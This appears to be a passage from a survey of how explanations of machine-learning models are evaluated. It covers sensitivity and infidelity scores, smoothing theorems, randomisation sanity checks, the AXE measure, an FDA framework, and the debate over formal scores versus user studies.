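Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz ratio diverge when an explanation changes abruptly. Many neural networks use units that output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so their gradients jump at the thresholds. If one such jump changes the attribution by 1 and lies 0.001 from the input, and the attribution is otherwise constant, max-sensitivity is 1 and the Lipschitz ratio is about 1,000. The ratio grows without limit as the input approaches the threshold. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite whenever the attributions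 do. Subhash and colleagues note that a limit on the Lipschitz ratio forces explanations to converge as the inputs do, which rules out the abrupt jumps that a limit on max-sensitivity still allows.

Neither score has a natural pass mark. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of the ratio is ideal and use it only to compare methods. They also had to adapt it for COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset whose columns are mostly categories. Because a category can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.1, they compared each record with similar records in the test data.

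### Why sampling can miss the worst case

Both formulas take a maximum over infinitely many nearby inputs. In practice, researchers usually draw a few at random, recompute the explanation for each and report the largest change. Yeh and colleagues drew 50. Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives a default of 10, and Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, uses 200. Recomputing the explanation for many inputs takes a long time with slow methods such as SHAP.

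The largest change found by sampling never exceeds the true maximum, and with many features it can fall far short. Suppose an explanation of a 28 × 28 pixel image changes only when the image moves in one particular direction. A random perturbation of length r typically moves the image about r/28 in that direction, since 28 is the square root of the number of pixels. Even with 50 samples, the largest movement in that direction would usually be only about a tenth of r, the distance moved in the worst case.

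Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, measured the shortfall by comparing random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most damaging perturbations found so far. Each method had 500,000 samples per image. These are their average estimates of max-sensitivity over 100 images from each collection:

| Images | Random sampling | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
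| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15.2 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 38.5 | 328.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.3 | 192.2 |

The search optimised a related measure of difference rather than this score. Its results are also lower limits, since a better search might find a higher score.

Large changes in an explanation can be very rare. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, only about 1 in 200,000 random perturbations kept the classification but produced an inconsistent explanation, compared with almost half in a similar test on CIFAR-10. A researcher who has drawn 10 samples cannot easily tell which case applies.

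Bhatt and colleagues proposed reporting the average change instead. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average, and a few outliers do not determine the result. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, uses both the average and the sampled maximum. The average suits a user who meets ordinary variation in the data, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for the rare bad case.

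Scores with the same name may also measure different things. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports "Max Sensitivity" from 10 samples and states that this is not an exact worst-case bound. The score's formula divides by the size of the perturbation, so it is closer to the Lipschitz ratio.

### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

The word has three other uses in this literature, and in all of them sensitivity is something an explanation should have.

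One meaning of sensitivity is an axiom from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the model's output differs too, that feature must receive some credit. Plain gradients can violate this axiom. Suppose a model's output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then levels off. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no credit, even though resetting it to a baseline of 0 would change the output. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because its attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

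Another is in the name of Sensitivity-n, the fidelity test from Ancona and colleagues.

The third use concerns the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If someone replaces them with random numbers, the explanation should change. Adebayo and colleagues reported that several methods lacked this sensitivity, and *A Note about* (2018) replied that, at least for Integrated Gradients, the finding came from how they had compared the heatmaps.

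### The constant explanation

An explanation method can get a perfect max-sensitivity score by ignoring the input. For example, a method that returns (1, 1, 1) for every input scores 0 because its explanation never changes. Yeh and colleagues call this optimum "vacuous".

The problem shows up in the infidelity score in this case. The explanation (1, 1, 1) has an infidelity of 4 over the seven removals used earlier for the three-feature model, compared with 8/7 for gradient × input and 4/7 for the Shapley values. For example, it predicts a drop of 2 when *a* and *b* are removed, but the actual drop is 5.

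An uninformative explanation can still beat a real method on both scores at a single input. At (1, 1, 1), the constant (1.9, 1.9, 1.9) has an infidelity of 1.12, slightly better than the 1.14 of gradient × input. It therefore beats gradient × input on both scores while giving no indication of which feature matters most. At (1, 1, 0), however, both real methods give (3, 0, 0) and predict the effect of every removal exactly, while the constant is wrong about removing *a*, *b* or both. Researchers therefore need to average infidelity over varied inputs before giving much weight to a low sensitivity.

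### When an explanation should change

Sometimes an explanation should change when the input changes only slightly. For example, if a lender's model adds 4 points to the risk score of any loan longer than 36 months, an explanation should attribute 0 points to the loan's term for a 36-month application and 4 points for a 37-month one. A method that attributed 2 points to the term in both cases would be more stable but wrong both times.

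Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the explanation from the sensitivity of the model. If the model's behaviour changes quickly, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too. They warn that a strict limit on the Lipschitz ratio makes explanations unresponsive to all small changes in the input, including those that reverse the prediction. A partial remedy is to count only perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. Quantus has an option for this, but it is off by default.

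Huang and colleagues also treat excessive stability as a failure. They searched for slightly altered images that the model misclassified but whose explanations stayed almost the same. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, these explanations had an average correlation of 0.93 with the original explanations. They would score well on max-sensitivity, although a person looking at the heatmap would get no hint that the classification had changed.

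It is less clear what to do when a model is unstable in ways that seem accidental. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an image classifier that relies on the object but also on background noise, with different noise mattering in different images. They suggest that whether an explanation should show the noise depends on its purpose. An engineer tracing a fault needs to see it. Someone using the model to learn about the thing it predicts needs to see what the model relies on consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. For that person, low sensitivity is a reason to accept a less literal account of the model.

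### Two theorems about smoothing

An explanation can also be less stable than the model it describes, and then stability and fidelity may improve together. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the explanation's predictions vary much more around an input than the model's output does, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby, because widely varying predictions cannot all match an output that hardly changes.

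Their remedy is smoothing, which replaces an explanation with a weighted average of the explanations of nearby inputs:

Φₖ(x) = ∫ Φ(z) k(x, z) dz

The kernel k gives each nearby input z a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The SmoothGrad method uses bell-shaped weights to average the gradients at these inputs.

The first theorem concerns sensitivity. With S for max-sensitivity at a fixed radius, it states

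S(Φₖ, x) ≤ ∫ S(Φ, z) k(x, z) dz

The smoothed explanation is no more sensitive than the original explanation is on average around x. This doesn't guarantee an improvement at x itself, because the original explanation could be stable at x but unstable nearby. In the three-feature model, smoothing gradient × input with independent, symmetric noise changes nothing. The average of *bc* is still *bc*, so the sensitivity remains 0.41.

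The second theorem concerns infidelity:

infidelity(Φₖ, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × ∫ infidelity(Φ, z) k(x, z) dz

To define the constants, write Δ(z) = f(z) − f(z − I) for the actual output drop at z under a perturbation I. Averaging over perturbations and over inputs z near x,

C₁ = max over x of E(Δ(z) − Δ(x))² / E(I·Φ(z) − Δ(x))²

C₁ is small when the model's drops vary little compared with the errors that neighbouring explanations make about x. C₂ has the same denominator, but its numerator averages the errors over z before squaring them. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when errors in opposite directions cancel.

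Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but this condition is too loose. The factor 1 − 2√C₁ is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5 it is about −0.41, which would put a negative upper limit on an average of squares, which can't be negative. The proof works for C₁ below 1/4, so the theorem still holds in that narrower range.

Smoothing is guaranteed to reduce the average infidelity only if C₂ is also at most 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, C₂ can be as high as 0.6, but if C₁ is 0.16, C₂ can be at most 0.2. A conference reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper asked whether anyone could estimate the two constants in practice. Without estimates, a user can learn from the theorem how smoothing can help, but not whether it will help with a particular model.

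An example from Yeh and colleagues shows how smoothing can improve fidelity. In a model with two inputs, the output rises only with the first input in one narrow band, only with the second in the next band, and so on. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the second input appears irrelevant. Yet raising it to 15.9 increases the output to 18. Smoothing the gradient by averaging it over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2. For a change small enough to stay inside the band, however, the original gradient is exact and the smoothed one is wrong. Smoothing therefore improves fidelity here only if the fidelity test uses changes large enough to cross several bands.

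### What smoothing did in experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images at a time, averaging explanations over 200 nearby points. They scaled every explanation to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so the score could range from 0 to 2. They rescaled explanations to fit as well as possible before measuring infidelity, so errors of scale do not raise the infidelity scores. The MNIST rows use the raw "local" attributions, and the other rows use those attributions multiplied by the input.

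| Images and method | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Infidelity before | Infidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
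| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

On MNIST, smoothing greatly improved both scores. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it roughly halved sensitivity but barely affected infidelity, so a researcher who looked only at sensitivity would overestimate the gain in fidelity.

The two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. On ImageNet, the explanation that Yeh and colleagues optimised for removing squares had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest sensitivity (1.33). This result counters another reviewer's objection that the two measures were so closely correlated that improving them together was unremarkable.

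Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the smoothing. Doubling σ halves this limit, and SmoothGrad approaches the constant explanation when σ is very large.

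Later work treats the conflict as general. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more stable. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that some popular methods produce smooth heatmaps because they in effect explain a smoother substitute for the model, and they measure the resulting gap. Neither result contradicts Yeh and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees an improvement only when its conditions on C₁ and C₂ hold.

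Developers who control training can make the model itself smoother instead. Tan and Tian prove that a stable model yields stable explanations without extra smoothing. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, every explanation method had lower sensitivity and infidelity on an MNIST network trained to resist adversarial perturbations than on an ordinary network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combined this kind of training with smoothing inside the network, which made explanations more stable and left a deletion-type fidelity score about the same. However, the adversarially trained network in that experiment was less accurate on ordinary images. This approach also changes the model being explained, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. For that situation, Subhash and colleagues advise looking for the most stable explanation among those that are faithful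 enough.

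## The case for evaluating explanations without people

The main argument for evaluating explanations without people is that fidelity is a relation between an explanation and a model, and a person who cannot see inside the model cannot check it. Cost is a secondary argument.

### Why people cannot judge fidelity

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against asking people to judge fidelity, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Someone looking at a heatmap can judge whether it seems plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject answer keys written by people, because these record what the model should have used, and an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong.

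Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since an implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how far a plausibility score can diverge from fidelity. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits. Its explanation is exact, because each pixel adds its weight times its value to the score for a digit. This explanation scored 100% in the pointing game with boxes drawn around the digits. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed the most to every digit's score. Accuracy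 stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still exact, but its pointing-game score fell to 0%.

The example makes the pointing game look slightly worse than it is. The corner pixel raises all ten scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between digits, and an explanation of that choice could reasonably leave it out.

A second experiment avoids this problem. An untrained image network classified about 0.1% of photographs correctly. After Wang and Wang altered the photographs imperceptibly to suit that network, it classified more than 99.9% correctly. They explained these predictions with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. The heatmaps picked out the objects much less precisely than a trained network's heatmaps did. They may still have been accurate, because the network had never learned what the objects look like, but a viewer might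 blame Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang argue that explanations are supposed to reveal such mismatches between a model and human expectations.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that need neither participants nor an answer key. Both remove what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes. The first randomises the network's weights:

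1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They tested Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, in 17 stages, and smaller networks for images of digits and clothing. To compare heatmaps, they used two measures of image similarity and the rank correlation between pixels, with and without the signs of the attributions.

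In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

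Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its heatmaps by Grad-CAM's. The heatmaps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, Guided Backprop's heatmaps changed but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

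Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between heatmaps stayed high when the signs of their values were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on how the researcher compares heatmaps, which was the objection in the 2018 reply about Integrated Gradients.

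### Why the failing heatmaps looked convincing

Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model. They give two reasons why an explanation method can behave like an edge detector.

Methods that multiply by the input can produce similar heatmaps for a trained network and one with random weights. Suppose five neighbouring pixels of a handwritten digit have the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and a trained network's slopes (gradients) for them are (2, −1, 3, −2, 1). Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 3, −2, 0). If random weights change the slopes to (−1, 2, −2, 1, 3), it gives (0, 0, −2, 1, 0). Both nonzero values have changed sign, but a heatmap that shows only the size of each number highlights the same two pixels in the same order. The black background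 gets zero whatever the network has learned, so the shape of the digit remains visible.

The other reason is the structure of image networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter across the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby responses are positive. In an even patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, making the edge visible even if the filter's weights are random. They suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

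A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the prediction "bird" will easily assume the outline is the reason for the prediction. Guided Backprop's heatmaps look cleaner than plain gradients, so people asked to rate heatmaps in a study could well have preferred Guided Backprop, the method that failed.

### What passing the test proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. If so, the two heatmaps will be similar even when the explanation method works properly.

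They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something that a random one would not single out. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, in this case the espresso, determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop's heatmaps for trained networks differed clearly from those for a random network. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's heatmaps highlighted only the espresso, while those for networks not trained on this task highlighted both.

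Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example heatmaps, which Adebayo and colleagues warned about, although Yona and Greenfeld knew the right answer for their artificial tasks. Their results show that Guided Backprop does depend on the model in some settings, but an engineer still could not use it to tell a trained network from a random one on ordinary photographs.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass the redesigned version, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

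Researchers still use the test, and some conclude too much from it. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule methods out. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), however, reports that its heatmaps changed when the weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. A method that filled the heatmap with random noise, using the weights only to seed the random-number generator, would also pass.

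### Further arguments for formal tests

A test that can only reject methods is still valuable if it checks something essential. Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity "the foundation of the entire evaluation process", because without it an explanation can be arbitrary. They rank stability next, followed by brevity and plausibility, which make an explanation easier to understand but are not evidence that it is true. They say the order may differ between applications.

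Formal tests can also cover far more cases. Rawal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, one of them random, on four datasets with two types of model. They averaged the scores for each of the 56 combinations over an entire dataset. A user study on that scale would need participants for all 56, and each participant could review only a small sample of records. Formal tests are also easier to repeat. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and their cultural background.

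Better performance by users can also be misleading as evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a deliberately false heatmap, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a user who accepts its answer when the heatmap looks sensible and reverses it otherwise will get all 100 right, even though every heatmap is false about which words mattered.

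Building this system would require already knowing when the classifier is wrong, but a weaker version could arise by accident. If heatmaps tend to look messier for unusual inputs, and the model makes more mistakes on those inputs, users could benefit from the messiness without learning anything true about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring for some purposes but deny that it measures fidelity.

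### Toolkits and catalogues

Researchers no longer have to program each score themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 measures for feature attributions in the Quantus library, including fidelity, stability, complexity and randomisation tests. OpenXAI, a benchmark for tabular data, has 11. Six of these compare an explanation with the coefficients of a linear model, for example by checking whether the top features or their signs match. Two others are the prediction-gap scores described earlier, which add noise to features.

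Dembinsky and colleagues' own catalogue, VXAI, has 41 groups of measures, 18 of which directly address fidelity. The largest group, with 119 publications, contains measures that compare explanations with a known or human-made answer. Another 75 publications propose measures that remove or alter features in order of importance, and only five propose versions of the weight-randomisation test. These figures count publications that introduced a measure or a variant of one, so they do not show how often researchers use each measure.

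Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues advise using several complementary measures and comparing the scores with those of a random explanation. They also warn that a score is no longer independent evidence once a method has been designed to optimise it, and that scores cannot replace studies of whether an explanation helps people.

Velmurugan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies on tabular data and found 20 criteria for judging explanations without users. In one of their scenarios, a university wants to explain why an algorithm flagged a student as at risk. Because many explanation methods are available, the university first needs a shortlist for further assessment, which it can make using formal criteria.

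### AXE

Rawal and colleagues tried to design a score that avoids the weaknesses of earlier ones. They set out three principles:

- **Local contextualization.** A measure should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs. Comparing every explanation with one set of linear coefficients violates this.
- **Model relativism.** A measure should not always prefer the same explanation for different models. Boxes that people have drawn around objects violate this, because they stay the same whichever model is being explained.
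- **On-manifold evaluation.** A score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Scores that rely on invented inputs violate this.

Their own measure, AXE, uses only real records and the model's outputs for them. For each record, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k other records that are most similar on those features alone.
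3. Predict the model's output for the original record by averaging its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

The score is the proportion of records predicted correctly. This method resembles forward simulation, with a simple algorithm in place of the person. Rawal and colleagues cite user research suggesting that explanations are useful when they help people predict a model's behavior.

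For the diabetes patient described earlier, AXE gave SHAP a score of 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. AXE ignores signs, so it cannot resolve the disagreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients over body mass index.

Rawal and colleagues also tested whether AXE could detect fairwashing, in which someone manipulates a model so that its explanations hide discrimination. They used ten models that based their decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but were built to make LIME or SHAP name a harmless feature instead. A person would have little reason to doubt such an explanation. AXE scored the honest explanation above the false ones for all ten models. Of the two OpenXAI measures that add noise, one failed for three models and the other for seven, probably because they query the model on invented inputs, much as LIME and SHAP do.

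The test suited AXE well, since a single feature determined each decision and each explanation named a single most important feature. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a lender's model uses annual income but ignores monthly income, which is also in the dataset. Each applicant has the same nearest neighbours on either feature, so an explanation that wrongly names monthly income gets the same score as one that names annual income.

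### The framework from FDA staff

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) propose a four-step evaluation of explanations for medical devices that use AI. It combines formal scores with human tests. The first three steps assess consistency (their word for low sensitivity), plausibility, judged against experts' markings, and fidelity. The fourth assesses usefulness, meaning whether medical professionals perform the task better or faster with the explanation.

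Only explanations that pass the first three steps reach the fourth, which saves experts' time. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists did worse after seeing deliberately incorrect computer markings, which is another reason to remove misleading explanations early.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three steps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known location. They compared two heatmap methods. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network to see what each contributes, while Eigen-CAM summarises the main patterns in the network's internal activity. Heatmaps varied noticeably with X-ray dose and image rotation, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better and did better on fidelity. Covering the region Eigen-CAM marked as most important had little effect on the model's accuracy. They did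 not test usefulness in this case study, so it is unknown whether radiologists would have done better with Ablation-CAM.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument counts against assessing plausibility before fidelity. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that reveals this has high fidelity and low plausibility. If plausibility is a filter, the framework would discard the heatmap before anyone measured its fidelity, although it is the one a developer or regulator most needs to see.

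The framework sets no pass marks. Lago and colleagues say that any thresholds need a separate justification for each application.

### Rejecting methods and ranking them

An obvious objection to relying on formal scores is that they can rule out a method but cannot rank the remaining methods by usefulness. If an explanation must be faithful to be useful, a very low fidelity score is a good reason to discard it. But if two methods pass, the one with the higher score may be less useful, perhaps because its explanations are too long to follow.

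It is also hard to decide how faithful an explanation must be to pass. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will misrepresent the model for some inputs. A strict standard would therefore reject every method, and researchers could publish counterexamples indefinitely. A lenient standard accepts methods as different as plain gradients and Guided Backprop.

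Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating fidelity as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. This would allow comparisons between methods and is more realistic than demanding perfection. However, they want to say when a method is "*sufficiently faithful* to be useful in practice", and a formula alone cannot set that level. Someone has to find out how much error the users of an explanation can tolerate, so the earlier validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for is still needed.

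An explanation needs fidelity when someone acts on its description of the model, as when an engineer looks for a fault or a lender has to give the true reasons for a refusal. The case for formal tests is strongest there, because an explanation that misdescribes the model fails at its purpose, however much its readers like it. Some other uses do not require fidelity. In Jacovi and Goldberg's own thought experiment, false heatmaps led to perfect decisions.

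## The case for testing explanations on people

Researchers who want explanations tested on people think that explaining something means making someone understand it. On this view, a claim to have explained a model is partly a claim about a person's understanding, and a score computed without people does not test that part.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues draw on social science that treats an explanation as an attempt to fill a gap in someone's understanding. That gap depends on what the person already knows and what they need to know for their purpose, so the same explanation can be good for one person and useless to another. An engineer debugging a credit model may need a highly faithful explanation, while a loan officer may accept slightly less fidelity in a shorter one. But an explanation's fidelity score is the same for both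 readers, whether or not they can understand it.

Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee understanding. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites research in which people still found linear models confusing, and in which drawings of decision trees misled people into naming the top feature as the most important. The tree checks that feature first, but a later one may decide the case.

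Jacovi and Goldberg object that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. This is a reason not to rely on people's opinions of an explanation, but it is a weaker objection to forward simulation, because participants don't need to see inside the model to predict its output.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving. They also point out that a pharmaceutical company would not sell a drug based only on biological theory, simulations and trials on mice. The drug analogy still allows some role for formal scores, since laboratory tests help companies decide which drugs are worth a clinical trial. Suh and colleagues make one exception, for explanations that researchers use to make a scientific discovery, because experts can check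 the discovery directly.

### How often researchers run user studies

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of explainability papers include a user study, while 56% claim to test fidelity. The papers they reviewed came from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The 25 answers were also spread over all 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies.

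The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. It also included research on the internal workings of models, much of which isn't meant for a particular user. The 11% figure therefore applies to machine-learning research rather than the whole field, but the gap between 11% and 56% is probably too wide to be the result of coding errors.

Suh and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure, 0.7%. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainability in Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Those 128 papers are 54% of the 237 that mentioned such testing and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

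The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. It would be right only if none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything on people, and the search phrases did not include "user study", the usual name for such a test. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five included an evaluation with users. The estimates differ widely, but in all of them most papers have no user study.

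Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had difficulty explaining the results to end users. Twelve had used quantitative scores and four had run user studies. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

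They conclude that practitioners ignore formal scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter for their work. The survey results are consistent with this, but also with a simpler reason, such as practitioners not knowing which scores exist.

### Testing the explanation and its display

A user study tests both the explanation method and how its output is presented. A lender could show the same SHAP values as a bar chart, a ranked list or a paragraph, and people might understand one version but not another. Sokol and Vogt compare this to Arabic and Roman numerals, which can express the same quantities, although Arabic numerals are much easier to calculate with. If participants do badly, researchers cannot tell from a single test of the whole system whether the values were wrong or the chart was unclear.

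Sokol and Vogt therefore propose testing the parts separately before testing them together, as software engineers do. Researchers would use formal scores to check the algorithm that computes the explanation, and studies with people to check how the system displays the explanation and communicates with users. They would then test combinations of parts, and finally the complete system in the setting where people will use it. Researchers who tested only the algorithm could miss that an explanation is correct but ineffective, which wastes effort, while those who tested only the display could miss that it is effective but incorrect, which Sokol and Vogt consider dangerous.

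They expect this approach to reduce the number of user studies. In their view, a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals needs only formal tests, because earlier research has already tested that type of explanation thoroughly on people. However, they stress that results from one user study often do not apply to another task or audience. A bank could not assume that a display that worked for doctors would work for rejected applicants. The number of studies avoided therefore depends on how closely the new use resembles the one already tested.

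### Inconsistent measures

Researchers who agree on testing with people often disagree about what to measure. In 2025, specialists met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, to design experiments that others could reuse. Stumpf, Teso and Daly edited the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*. In a talk titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Stumpf complained that researchers describe and measure technical properties such as fidelity in different ways, that many explanations are never tested on people, and that the field has no consistent measures for such tests. Another speaker, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations.

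This makes results hard to combine. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with human evaluations and grouped them by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of people and AI. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Rong and colleagues found that results were often inconsistent, mainly because of differences in method. Replications could help settle such conflicts, but the Dagstuhl participants heard that few have been done.

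The seminar's report recommends both asking people how well they understand a system and testing them on it. Comparing the two results shows whether people are overconfident. The right test depends on the person's role, much as a driver needs to know how to operate a car while a mechanic needs to know how its parts work. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs faithful, stable explanations, but the report considers reliance and team performance irrelevant to auditing. It also advises checking an explanation's fidelity before running any user study, so even this report does not propose replacing formal tests with human ones.

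### Cost and small samples

User studies with members of the public can be fairly cheap. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a chat interface that corrects people who read too much into an explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, the researchers needed 318 participants across six groups. They recruited 320 online and paid each $6.10 for about 15 minutes, for a total of $1,952.

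A study needs many more participants if the expected effect is smaller. By the usual convention, a medium effect is 2.5 times as large as a small one, so detecting a small effect takes about 2.5² times as many people, or roughly 2,000 in this case. Researchers who compare two reasonably good explanation methods may well be looking for a small effect. They may also have to recruit more people than they can use. *CoAX* (2026), a forward-simulation study, kept 335 participants and excluded another 165 after checking whether they understood the instructions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow the interface, and some real users might not.

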